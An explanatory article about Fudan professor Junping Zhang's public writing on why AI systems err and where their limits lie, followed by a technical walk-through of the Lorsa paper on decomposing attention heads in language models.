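# Junping Zhang on the fallibility and limits of AI, and the Lorsa interpretability paper

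## Who Junping Zhang is and how he explains the errors of intelligent systems

Junping Zhang (张军平) is a professor in the College of Computing and Intelligence Innovation at Fudan University in Shanghai. He studies machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2018 he has also published essays and books, and made short videos, for the public about what AI can do, why it makes mistakes and how people might live with it. His 2025 book *The Bounds of Artificial Intelligence* (《人工智能的边界》) was named to that year's "China Good Books" list, one of the highest honours in Chinese publishing. Also in 2025, he and seven co-authors published a paper on Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), a method for breaking down the internal computations of large language models, which are neural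 networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write and program.

A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units. Each connection between units has a weight, and training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's answers are close to the correct ones. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, which is a large part of why these systems' mistakes are hard to predict.

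### A career in recognition

Zhang first worked with neural networks in the 1990s, according to the Fudan University newspaper article *做科普、当博主，“斜杠”教授不走寻常路* (2026). He then saw the field turn to statistical machine learning, which favoured smaller models with firmer mathematical guarantees, and later to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

Most of his own research concerns machines that recognise things. The scholarly directory X-MOL lists more than 100 papers by him, on faces, gait, crowds, traffic, rainfall and medical images. A 2004 paper with Stan Li and Jue Wang proposed a "nearest manifold" approach to recognising faces. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, but photographs of one person differ in only a few ways, such as light and pose, so they lie near a curved surface of few dimensions (a manifold). The method assigns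 a new photograph to the person whose surface is nearest. GaitSet, from 2019, identifies people by their walk and treats the images of a walking person as a set. Other papers estimate how many people are in a crowded scene, or remove noise from low-dose CT scans. Hongming Shan, a co-author on much of the medical work, completed his doctorate under Zhang in 2017, according to Fudan University's *世界人工智能大会青年优秀论文奖* (2023).

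Face and gait recognition systems routinely make errors. Such a system scores how well two recordings match and accepts the match if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lets in fewer strangers but turns away more rightful users, and lowering it does the reverse. As long as some strangers score higher than some rightful users, no threshold can eliminate both kinds of error.

### Two hands that fight each other

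Zhang's popular writing began by chance. In 2018 a reporter from *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报) asked him to explain generative adversarial networks, and he compared them to Zhou Botong, a character in Jin Yong's martial-arts novel *The Legend of the Condor Heroes* who practises by making his left hand fight his right. Zhang told the reporter that two networks oppose each other in the same way and both grow stronger.

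Wang Kunfeng, Zuo Wangmeng and colleagues (2018), in *生成式对抗网络*, trace the design to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014: one network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial samples such as pictures, and another, the discriminator, judges whether a sample is real or artificial. The two play a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. In the standard notation, training adjusts the discriminator D to raise, and the generator G to lower, the quantity

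E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real sample, z is random noise, D gives the probability that a sample is real, and E stands for an average.

Zhang's analogy captures the main idea, that two opposing parts of one system can replace a teacher who marks every picture. But Zhou Botong's hands have only each other to learn from, so the analogy leaves out the real pictures (x) that the discriminator also receives, without which the generator would have nothing to imitate. Unlike the hands, the two networks also do different jobs.

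The claim that both sides keep improving is the weakest part of the analogy. *生成式对抗网络及其计算机视觉应用研究综述*, a review from the same year (2018), found that these networks could produce convincing images, but that training could collapse or fail to converge and the output was hard to control. In a typical collapse, the generator produces little besides a few kinds of picture that pass the discriminator. Zhang had reason to know how the method behaves, since he co-authored a paper, published in 2019, that applied it to gait recognition. The analogy is a good first explanation for newspaper readers, but it only describes training that goes well.

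### The woman who reached 116

The newspaper piece was well received, and Zhang followed it with an essay on the website ScienceNet (科学网), which gave it the top spot. The title, 《深度学习，你就是那位116岁的长寿老奶奶》, means "Deep learning, you are that 116-year-old grandmother". The Fudan newspaper quotes his argument that deep learning resembles such a long life in that it doesn't need to follow the traditional rules, and finding one extremely powerful model is enough.

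Which rules? Zhang's sentence names none. The likeliest candidate, for someone who had worked through the statistical period, is the advice to keep a model small in relation to its data. Statistical learning theory supports that advice with bounds of roughly this form:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + a term that grows like √(d/n),

where n is the number of training examples and d measures how many different patterns the model could fit. If d is much larger than n, the right-hand side exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing. Deep networks often have far more weights than training examples, and many of them still do well on new cases. Zhang knew this theory from the inside. X-MOL lists an April 2018 paper by Xinxing Wu and Zhang on tighter bounds of just this sort.

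Still, an upper bound on error above 100 percent doesn't predict failure; it only gives no assurance of success. Large networks that work have therefore overturned a habit of model builders without contradicting the theorem. Zhang's comparison with rules of health holds up to this point, perhaps better than he needed it to. Smoking shortens life on average, and a smoker who lives to 116 doesn't disprove that.

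The woman's case fails as evidence because it is a single observation, and people talk about her because her age is extreme. Among billions of people, somebody has to be the oldest, whatever her habits, and a neighbour who copied those habits could not expect to reach 116. A good network is also an exception, but its builders can retrain it and test it on thousands of new cases.

If researchers try k models on n fresh test cases and keep the one with the best score, Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all k models at once, gives a 95 percent probability that every model's measured accuracy is within √(ln(40k)/(2n)) of its true accuracy. With 10,000 test cases, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for a single model and only about 2.3 for 1,000 models. So a researcher can pick the best of many models and have good grounds for trusting it, which nobody could do with the oldest person in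 a population.

The calculation supports half of Zhang's sentence, since one very powerful model can be enough if the aim is accurate answers. The other half, that traditional rules are unnecessary, does not follow, because the calculation depends on the traditional rule against grading a model on the examples it learned from. It also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. When they do not, the margin of 2.3 points is meaningless, and many of the best-known failures of deep learning start with such a mismatch.

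Zhang still holds the underlying idea. In a September 2026 talk, which Yicai (第一财经) reported in *复旦大学教授张军平：AI时代人类需守住三种能力* (2026), he argued that there is no need to describe the human mind with the simple rules civilisation has collected, because AI can learn more complicated ones from data.

### Error-Prone Intelligent Agents

Tsinghua University Press published Zhang's first popular book on AI, *Error-Prone Intelligent Agents* (《爱犯错的智能体》), in 2019. The book and the earlier grandmother essay both predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and neither is a comment on chatbots.

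The Chinese word 智能体 in the title is the usual translation of "agent", meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In 2026 it commonly refers to AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out tasks, but it did not have that narrow sense in 2019, the book's date. X-MOL gives the book a looser English title, *Errors Favor Intelligent Beings*, and "beings" would be an odd word for software alone. The agents who err very probably include people.

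Zhang has since published *A Minimalist History of Artificial Intelligence* (《人工智能极简史》), *The Bounds of Artificial Intelligence*, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Humans?* (《人工智能会超越人类吗？》), *Human-Machine Hybrid-Augmented Intelligence* (《人机混合增强智能》) and two guides for graduate students. Chai Hongfeng (柴洪峰, 2025) wrote a preface to *The Bounds of Artificial Intelligence*.

The looser English title also suggests a stronger claim than the Chinese one. Intelligent agents plainly do make mistakes often, but saying that errors *favour* them would mean that error is part of how intelligence works.

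There is a fair argument for this. Suppose a learner has to sort four mushrooms into safe and poisonous and has seen the right answer for three. Either answer for the fourth is consistent with what it has seen, so whichever it gives could be wrong. A table of the three known answers never makes a mistake, but only because it gives no answer for the fourth mushroom, which makes it useless there. Any system that goes beyond its evidence therefore risks error. This does not show that a learner will err often, or that a more intelligent one will err more, and in practice better learners make fewer mistakes on the same task.

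Error is also useful in machine learning, because training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how far an answer is from the right one. If a network gives the probability 0.7 to "cat" for a picture that does show a cat, the squared loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and the training procedure changes the weights so that the probability rises towards 1. Learning stops at zero loss because there is nothing left to correct. In *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI*, Campolo (2026) treats this notion of error as part of the history of knowledge and uses error to examine what people count as knowledge. But the errors that worry users happen when a system meets a new case in the world, where usually nobody has supplied the right answer as they did in training.

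### Whose mistake is it?

If people and machines are both agents, it matters whether they make mistakes in the same way. In one of Zhang's own examples, the user makes the mistake, and the recognition software may work perfectly. In a 2021 video he warned viewers not to use face authentication while bathing. The idea came from his image-processing course, where he was teaching masks. A mask is a grid of ones and zeros that multiplies an image, so that the pixels under a one stay visible and the rest go blank. The user sees a face in a frame and assumes that the camera records only the face, but Zhang told the Fudan newspaper that the front camera can take in more of the body.

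People pass other errors on to machines. Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊, 2020) reported that a doctor at St George's, a London medical school, wrote a program in 1982 to screen applicants. Its choices largely matched those of the human selectors, which the management took as proof that it worked. The program also deducted 15 points from any applicant without a European name. Comparing its choices with the selectors' could not reveal this prejudice, because the selectors shared it.

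Intelligent systems also make mistakes that hardly any person would make. The same article describes image classifiers that, with full confidence, labelled an upside-down fire engine a sled and wavy or striped patterns a centipede or a panda. A child who knows fire engines recognises one on its roof, but a classifier trained on upright vehicles has learned which arrangements of pixels go with the label, and turning the picture over destroys that arrangement. The test-set calculations cannot rule out this failure, because the test pictures were upright too.

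The essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* argues for this difference from a security perspective. People have spent centuries building safeguards against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because repetition makes them careless, and hospital staff mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. These measures work because people recognise the patterns in human mistakes. Rotation would not help with a classifier, because it does not tire and an identical copy would make the same mistake. Counting the instruments would help whether a person or a machine had left one behind. So "error-prone" may describe people and machines equally well but give little guidance on how to protect anyone from their mistakes.

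Zhang himself now stresses the contrast. Wenhui Daily (文汇报) reported in *小狗会的题AI却不会，这场讲座让人“放下焦虑”* (2026) that he cited a puzzle in a 2026 lecture about taking a ten-metre bamboo pole through a city gate. A language model that is strong in mathematics may get it wrong, while a small dog turns the pole and trots through. Mathematics could mislead here because, for a gate three metres wide and four metres high, Pythagoras' theorem gives a diagonal of five metres, which is shorter than the pole. But the diagonal matters only if the pole stays parallel to the gate. Carried end first, the pole needs an opening no wider than its own thickness.

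The dog's task is different from the model's. The dog has a pole in its mouth and a gate in front of it, and can try again when the pole catches, while the model must work out from a sentence which facts about poles and gates are relevant. A single riddle is also weak evidence, because once the answer is published, a later model can repeat it without being any better at the next riddle. Still, the puzzle illustrates well an error of framing, in which every step of the calculation is correct but the result answers the wrong question.

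## His arguments about the limits of AI and the future of people beside it

In 2023 Hunan Science and Technology Press asked Zhang for a book on the applications of AI, as a companion to his *Minimalist History*. According to the Fudan newspaper, he thought applications alone would make a thin book, so he decided to write about what AI can do, what it cannot do and where it is going. *The Bounds of Artificial Intelligence* became the first popular book on AI to make the China Good Books list. It uses cases and cartoons, with no formulas or code.

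The cover sums up the book in three phrases. "Everywhere" (无处不在) ends in a comma because Zhang treats the spread of AI as a fact. "All-powerful" (无所不能) ends in a question mark because he thinks AI is not all-powerful. "Unlimited future" (未来无限) ends in an exclamation mark because of the possibilities he sees in people and machines living together.

Zhang first wanted to call the book *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (《人工智能的极限》), in homage to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose *What Computers Can't Do* used that phrase as the subtitle of its 1979 edition. Lu Ruqian (陆汝钤), an academician whom Zhang reveres as a teacher, objected that the book also dealt with applications and the future. They considered several alternatives, and Zhang settled on 边界, "boundary" or "bounds", because a boundary can move. As evidence he pointed to programs that beat human players at draughts around 1956,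 at chess in 1996 and at Go in 2016. (IBM's Deep Blue took a game from the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 but won the match only in 1997.) He told the newspaper that the English word "bounds" still means limits, so in a sense he had kept his first idea.

The two titles imply different claims. A limit is something no computer will ever pass, so a single success would refute the claim. A boundary is what machines can do in a given year. That claim is easier to defend, but readers learn little from it without an explanation of why some tasks are harder for machines than others.

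In the preface, Chai (2025) is more openly sceptical about the pace of progress. He writes that AI researchers brought on most of the field's past "winters" by overestimating how far and how fast it could advance. He sees similar signs of excess optimism now, and adds that misleading popular accounts by some bloggers may make matters worse. He also credits the book with showing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is still some time away. The wording on both points is Chai's, not Zhang's. Chai is right about the history, since funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s after large promises. But that history is a poor guide to any particular forecast. Within fifteen months of the preface, AI had settled a famous open problem in theoretical computer science.

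### What Zhang takes from Dreyfus

The section on Dreyfus's criticism and predictions fills only four pages of the book, yet Zhang says it took him the longest. He had to work through *What Computers Can't Do* and then reconsider it in light of today's AI.

Dreyfus was writing about the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, in which programs handled symbols according to explicit rules. He argued that its builders assumed that the mind works by applying formal rules to separate pieces of information, that people can write down all knowledge in that form, and that the world divides into facts that mean the same in every context. His main objection was that relying on rules leads to a regress. A driver who knows the rule "stop at a red light" also knows that she should go if a police officer waves her on. A programmer can add that exception as another rule, but the program then needs a rule for recognising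 when the exception applies, such as whether the officer is waving at her or at a cyclist, and that rule has exceptions too. A computer with only rules can't end this regress, but people don't get stuck in it. Dreyfus concluded that at some point they stop using rules and simply see what matters, because they have bodies, needs and long experience of a shared world.

This is a good explanation of why rule-based programs failed at common sense. It is a much weaker argument against neural networks, which learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart gave networks a better chance than symbolic programs, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of the brain's structure, and perhaps also had human needs and a human body.

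Zhang accepts part of Dreyfus's argument but is not simply a sceptic. In September 2026 he said that AI need not describe the mind with civilisation's simple rules, which is close to Dreyfus's starting point. Dreyfus concluded that computers would fail, whereas Zhang concludes that they should learn the more complicated regularities from data. He also expects many disciplines to come together gradually within the framework of AI research, Yicai reported.

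Protein structure, which Chai counts among the field's successes, is a good example for Zhang's argument. A network can predict a protein's shape from its sequence, although nobody has a short formula for doing so. But scientists want more from a law than predictions about cases like the ones they already have. In 1846 astronomers used Newton's law of gravitation to work out where an unseen planet had to be, and found Neptune. A model fitted only to the paths of the known planets would have given them no reason to look there. The disciplines seem more likely to come to share a method than to merge.

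Su Hao (苏昊), the first director of Fudan University's institute for general physical intelligence, also defends Dreyfus's point about the body. In a keynote on 17 July 2026, which the university published, he argued that language is only a projection of the world. A model can describe a cup breaking on the floor but has never felt the weight of one. Su attributes much of language models' tendency to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods fluently, to this lack of a body. He is optimistic that the remedy is to let models act in the physical world and get feedback when they are wrong. That might well help with errors about physical objects, but it is harder to see how it would stop a model from inventing a court case, since lawyers avoid that mistake by looking the case up.

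### Tasks that can be standardised

In his talk "The Age of AI: How Can Humanity Coexist?" (《人工智能时代：人类如何共存？》) in Shanghai on 12 September 2026, Zhang said that once people can standardise a learning-related task, or turn it into a program or a fixed procedure, AI can do it better than they can.

Board games fit the claim well. They have fixed rules and a clear result, and a program can play millions of practice games. Outside games, if a task counts as "standardised" only after a machine has mastered it, Zhang's claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. A better test is whether answers are easy to check, which can be judged in advance. A game of Go has a winner, and software passes or fails its tests. When checking is easy, a system can make many attempts and learn from the successful ones without a teacher.

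Read in this way, the claim has held up very well, and the threat from AI extends beyond routine work such as form-filling to original research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Specialists had worked on the conjecture for years, and mathematicians had no standard procedure for finding this proof, only for checking it. OpenAI also supplied a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

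Zhang doesn't seem to draw the line there. Wenhui Daily reported that, in a public lecture later in September, he described AI in research as moving from completing lines of code towards a "fully automated research intern", while people concentrate on expressing what they want and checking the goal. Those are sensible jobs for people to keep, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but it can't test whether the theorem was worth proving.

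### What people find easy

In both September talks, Zhang said that machines easily do what people find complicated but have difficulty with what people find easy. This is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could more easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Zhang's dog with the bamboo pole illustrates the paradox. Like Moravec, he explains it by evolution, saying that life on Earth has had nearly four billion years to develop these abilities and that AI cannot easily imitate them.

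The figure overstates the difference, because life consisted of single cells for most of that time. Animals with nervous systems go back perhaps 600 million years, which is still far longer than people have been doing mathematics, so the contrast holds.

A more serious difficulty is that the time evolution needed is a poor guide to how long engineers will need. Evolution works by random variation and selection, without a goal, whereas engineers can study the finished product and copy what is useful. Gliding and flapping animals took many millions of years to appear, but the Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane after a few years' work.

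A rival explanation is that robots lack data. Language models could learn from the enormous amount of text people had already written, but nobody has recorded on that scale what hands feel when they tie a shoelace. In 智东西's interview *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, predicted that wearable sensors and brain signals would become the core sources of data for training robots. He expected robots to reach human level in everyday work within two or three years, if researchers could solve the problems of physical common sense and energy use. If Huang is right about the data, money and sensors can reduce the obstacle fairly quickly, whereas Zhang's explanation suggests a longer wait.

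Robot results from November 2026 give each of them some support. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, in a proof of concept. That is impressive for work that requires sight and touch, but a factory might still hesitate. If the figure applies to each part and failures are independent, the chance of handling 100 parts in a row without a failure is less than 2 percent (0.96 to the power of 100). In a broader test, *Can Language Models Drive a Humanoid Robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

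A model that can help with research mathematics but fails at four in ten simulated errands is still a fair example of Moravec's paradox. But the model wasn't built specially for robots, and its 61 successes are far from zero. In the talk, Zhang cautiously called the imitation "not so easy", which leaves room for it to happen soon. The evidence supports his view that it is difficult now, but gives little reason to expect it to remain so.

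### Statistics and individuality

Zhang also argued that AI, however powerful, produces "a statistical result" and so cannot reflect individuality. He concluded that people should hold on to critical thinking, imagination, and their own character and viewpoint.

The description of the output is correct. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each word or fragment of a word), given everything before it:

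P(next word | all the words so far).

The program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the text so far, so if it includes fifty letters by one person, that person's turns of phrase become more likely and other people's less likely. A statistical method may therefore imitate one individual rather well instead of producing average prose.

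A statistical system also does not have to repeat what is common. Zhang's own lecture contained the best-known counterexample, the 37th move in the second game of the 2016 match that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, won 4–1 against Lee Sedol. Professional players thought the move was a blunder, but it later proved brilliant. DeepMind's researchers reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned the statistics of human play but chose the move anyway, because its search and its practice against itself indicated that the move would help it win. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a more recent case. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the problem, said that the proof rests on a completely new construction.

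Zhang could reply that these are examples of originality, and he was talking about individuality. The distinction is real, since a mathematical construction can be new without expressing anyone's point of view. He recommends that his audiences write with 活人感, the sense that a living person is behind the words. Readers of a famine memoir want the writer to have lived through the famine, and an invented memoir disappoints them however well it is written. No improvement in AI changes that. But this protects human writers only when readers know who wrote the text and want a sense of a living person from it, which they don't from documents such as invoices.

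His practical advice is better supported than the theory behind it. When thousands of applicants ask one model for a cover letter, their letters come from much the same probabilities and tend to sound alike, so an applicant with something particular to say gains by saying it herself. Critical thinking is also worth keeping because AI systems still make errors. Imagination is the weakest item on his list if he means that machines have none, since AlphaGo's Move 37 gave good reason to doubt that ten years ago.

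### Which jobs are exposed

Zhang concludes from his claims about standardised tasks and bodily skill that AI threatens white-collar jobs built on standard, learned tasks more than it threatens manual jobs. At the later lecture, he cited a forecast by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to support this. He also expects new occupations to appear, such as the "AI interpreter" (AI解读师).

American employment has moved in the direction he describes. Axios reported in *1m+ Missing Jobs* (November 2026) that an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came almost entirely from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

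The analysts name AI only as a possible cause, and they are right to be cautious because of the dates. In April 2023 GPT-4 was one month old, and few employers could have reorganised an office around it. Interest rates had risen sharply over the preceding year, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either could have started the decline, and AI could have deepened it later. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

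The division between white-collar and blue-collar work is rather rough. Packing car parts on a production line is manual work, but it is so standardised that a robot can now attempt it. A plumber in an old house meets a different arrangement of pipes every day. By Zhang's own reasoning, the packer should be more exposed to automation than the plumber, and perhaps more than an office worker who spends the day calming angry clients.

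Since nobody can predict which industry AI will hit first, Zhang advises people to combine several skills, read widely and learn to use AI. He recommends becoming a "hexagon warrior" (六边形战士), Chinese slang for someone who scores highly on all six axes of a chart of abilities. He follows the advice himself. Besides teaching and writing, he makes music, runs, holds instructor certificates in swimming and snowboarding, and once registered as a ride-hailing driver to see how the platform assigns orders.

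This is the investor's argument for diversification, and it has the same weak point. Suppose that a person has n equal sources of income, each of which varies by σ, and that every pair has a correlation of ρ. Her average income then varies by

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With six unrelated sources (ρ = 0), the variation falls by 59 percent. If ρ is 0.8, because one new model can depress the pay for all six at once, it falls by only 9 percent. A hexagon of skills like writing, translating and programming would probably be fragile in this way. Zhang's snowboarding certificate may do more for his security than another desk skill would, at least while Moravec's paradox holds. Learning a sixth skill also takes time away from the first, which matters in trades where only the best earn well.

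### The camera and the circle on the screen

The reports of the two September talks contain no statement by Zhang on existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They also do not mention face authentication. In 2021 Zhang warned viewers to keep their clothes on when using it, and the warning became a trending topic again in March 2026.

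The circular mask changes only the picture on the screen. The full image, including the user's shoulders and the bathroom behind her, is still in the phone's memory, and the app may store it or send it to a server.

Shen Chuanning (沈传宁), an information-security specialist, confirmed to Jiefang Daily (解放日报, 2026) in *“人脸识别时要穿衣服”冲上热搜* that the circle only guides the user into position. At the usual distance and angle, an ordinary front camera rarely captures the whole body but does capture part of it below the face. He added that the background plays no part in the comparison, because the system finds the face in the image, converts it into a string of numbers and compares those numbers with a stored set. Shen's claim that this conversion is irreversible is too strong. Guangcan Mai and colleagues showed in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018) that an attacker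 can rebuild a face from such numbers well enough to fool a recognition system.

An attacker who did so would recover a face, not a body, so Zhang's warning concerns the original image and what the app does with it, which users cannot see from the screen. A developer could remove most of the risk by applying the mask before the app saves or sends anything. Until users can tell which apps do this, getting dressed first is sound advice.

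## Attention superposition and how Lorsa takes attention apart

Zhang's description of AI output as "a statistical result" does not explain how a language model arrives at its probabilities. Interpretability research tries to explain this by studying what a neural network computes inside. Zhang co-authored one such attempt, the Lorsa paper *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper replaces a model's attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, with thousands of small components that people can study one at a time.

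### What an attention head does

Nearly all large language models use a design called the Transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Two kinds of layer then update these lists in turn. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process information at a single position in the text, while attention layers move it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

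An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. At each word, a head first settles how much weight to give to that word and each earlier one. It computes a query vector q from the current word i and a key vector k from every word j up to that point, and turns the matches between them into weights:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors and l runs over the same words as j. The weights add up to 1. The head then computes a value vector from each word, averages these vectors using the weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the current word's list. Queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, and values determine what the head copies.

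Induction heads are the best-known example. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again. An induction head gives a high weight to "Potter", because it followed "Harry" the first time, and copies it forward, making "Potter" the likely next word. When researchers switch such heads off, the model gets much worse at this kind of repetition, so the heads help produce the behaviour.

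### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

Most components are harder to interpret. A single neuron can respond to both academic citations and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A model that keeps 768 numbers per word has only 768 perpendicular directions for storing information, but text has far more properties worth recording, so the model may use extra directions that overlap.

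A list of two numbers can represent three properties. Three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can each stand for one property. If only the first property is present, the list equals the first arrow, and its dot products with the three arrows are 1, −½ and −½. Ignoring the negative results correctly identifies the first property. If all three properties are present equally, the arrows cancel and the information is lost, so the scheme works only when few properties occur together.

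A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such properties. It takes a list of numbers x from inside the model, computes activations for a large set of features, keeps only the K largest and rebuilds the list from them:

z = TopK(W_e x + b_e),  x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Because the SAE must represent each word with only a few features, many of the features it learns have a recognisable meaning. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, a later paper from the same Fudan group, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) caution that the practical success of these methods does not directly test the superposition hypothesis.

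### The evidence for attention superposition

Attention superposition is the same idea applied to heads. One head mixes several functions, and one function is spread over several heads.

Some heads plainly have more than one function. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also help form acronyms and copy words. He and colleagues also cite a study that tried to interpret every head in the language model GPT-2 and failed for more than 90 percent of them. That is weaker evidence, since a head may look meaningless only because the researchers' tools are poor.

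Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team tested the other half of the hypothesis in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a substitute for attention with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and let each feature draw on a mixture of the original heads. When they tied each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features made less sense. The team considered this moderate evidence for the hypothesis and asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

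In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke down the weights of a small four-layer model, rather than its activity, and found specialised components that span several heads. This similar result makes it less likely that the spread across heads is an artefact of one method.

To measure how common attention superposition is, He and colleagues traced the heads that Lorsa learned for Pythia-160M, a small open research model, back to the original heads, and counted how many originals it took to account for 90 percent of each. They report in the main text that about 25 percent of the learned heads are spread over several original heads. In their appendix, however, about half of the learned heads come mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three, so about half are spread over at least two. The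 25 percent may count only learned heads that need three or more.

Both figures depend on the 90 percent threshold. A unit with 85 percent attributed to one head and 10 percent to another counts as spread over two heads, even though the first accounts for most of it.

### Lorsa step by step

Lorsa receives the same input as the original attention layer and learns to produce the same output. Each Lorsa head computes attention weights A_ij from queries and keys, as an ordinary head does. From each word j it then takes a single number, v_j, whereas an ordinary head in Pythia-160M takes 64. The head's activation at word i is the weighted sum

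z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.

Suppose a text has already included "thank you" and has just reached "thank" again. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the earlier "you", where v is 5, and 0.1 to words where v is 0, its activation is 4.5. Lorsa does this calculation for every head in the layer, keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. It multiplies each remaining activation by that head's own fixed output direction, w, and adds up the results:

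output_i = Σ z_i w, summed over the K heads it kept.

Training reduces the average squared difference between this output and the original layer's.

The numbers in the example are invented, but Pythia-160M has a similar Lorsa head. It raises the probability of "you" after words such as "thank", "with" and "do" if the same pair appeared earlier in the text. Two of the original heads, both induction heads, share this function almost equally, so someone studying only one of them would see only part of it.

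Restricting each head to one number makes its activation easy to trace. The terms A_ij v_j show exactly how much each earlier word contributed, a breakdown called the *z pattern*. Researchers can also trace an SAE feature back to earlier words, but only by adding up the contributions of all the original heads, so they can't attribute the feature to a single attention pattern.

The researchers trained Lorsa on every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, using 800 million tokens of text for each. The figures below are for one layer.

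| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query-key weights in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Weights in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Weights in Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa describes what attention does at any one word more simply than the layer it replaces, though it has eight times as many weights and so is not simpler overall. In Pythia, 64 numbers describe what attention adds at a word, while the original heads work with 768 (12 × 64).

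The Lorsa heads are also only partly independent of one another. Groups of 64 in Pythia, and of 128 in Llama, share query and key weights, so Pythia's 6,000 heads have only 96 distinct attention patterns. Sharing saves computing resources. The alternative was to give each head its own, shorter queries and keys, but accuracy fell sharply once these were shorter than the original head's.

The authors checked whether Lorsa was just reusing the original heads' attention patterns. When they froze the query and key weights at their original values, Lorsa failed to explain 12.4 percent of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 11.2 percent when those weights started at the same values but could change during training. Training therefore improved on the original patterns, but those patterns were already enough to explain most of the variation. The gain is modest next to the two- to fourfold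 difference at Anthropic, though the two teams measured different things.

### How Lorsa heads handle 36+62

The clearest example comes from Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "36+62=". Before the model can answer, it has to bring both numbers to the position of the equals sign. Three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number. One is active when that number is between 27 and 43, another when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and another when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. The last digit must therefore be 6, and the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6 is 36.

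Three more heads do the same for the second number. Their conditions are that it lies between 55 and 99, lies between 38 and 63, and ends in 2. The ranges overlap from 55 to 63, where only 62 ends in 2.

He and colleagues worked out these conditions by plotting each head's activity over a 100 × 100 grid of possible sums. The mix of conditions agrees with earlier research that found unrelated rules of thumb in the neurons language models use for arithmetic. The six heads only fetch the numbers, so they don't explain how the model gets 98 from them.

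The conditions are also tidier than some of the other evidence. When the same heads were labelled from their z patterns, the first three became "near 30", "ending with 4 or 6" and "ending with 7, sometimes 6". Those labels would fit 26 as well as 36. A head also doesn't keep one meaning everywhere. In multiplication, the head for a second number ending in 2 responds when that number is 2 or 12. A similar head for numbers ending in 4 is also strongly active on a football team's 4-4-2 formation.

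### Testing the heads

Hand-picked examples can make a method look better than it is, so the authors also ran an automated test on Pythia-160M. OpenAI's GPT-4o read eight passages in which a Lorsa head was especially active and summed up the head's function in a sentence. GPT-4o then used that sentence to predict the head's activity in four passages where it was strongly active and four random ones. Closer predictions earned higher scores. The authors tested SAE features the same way.

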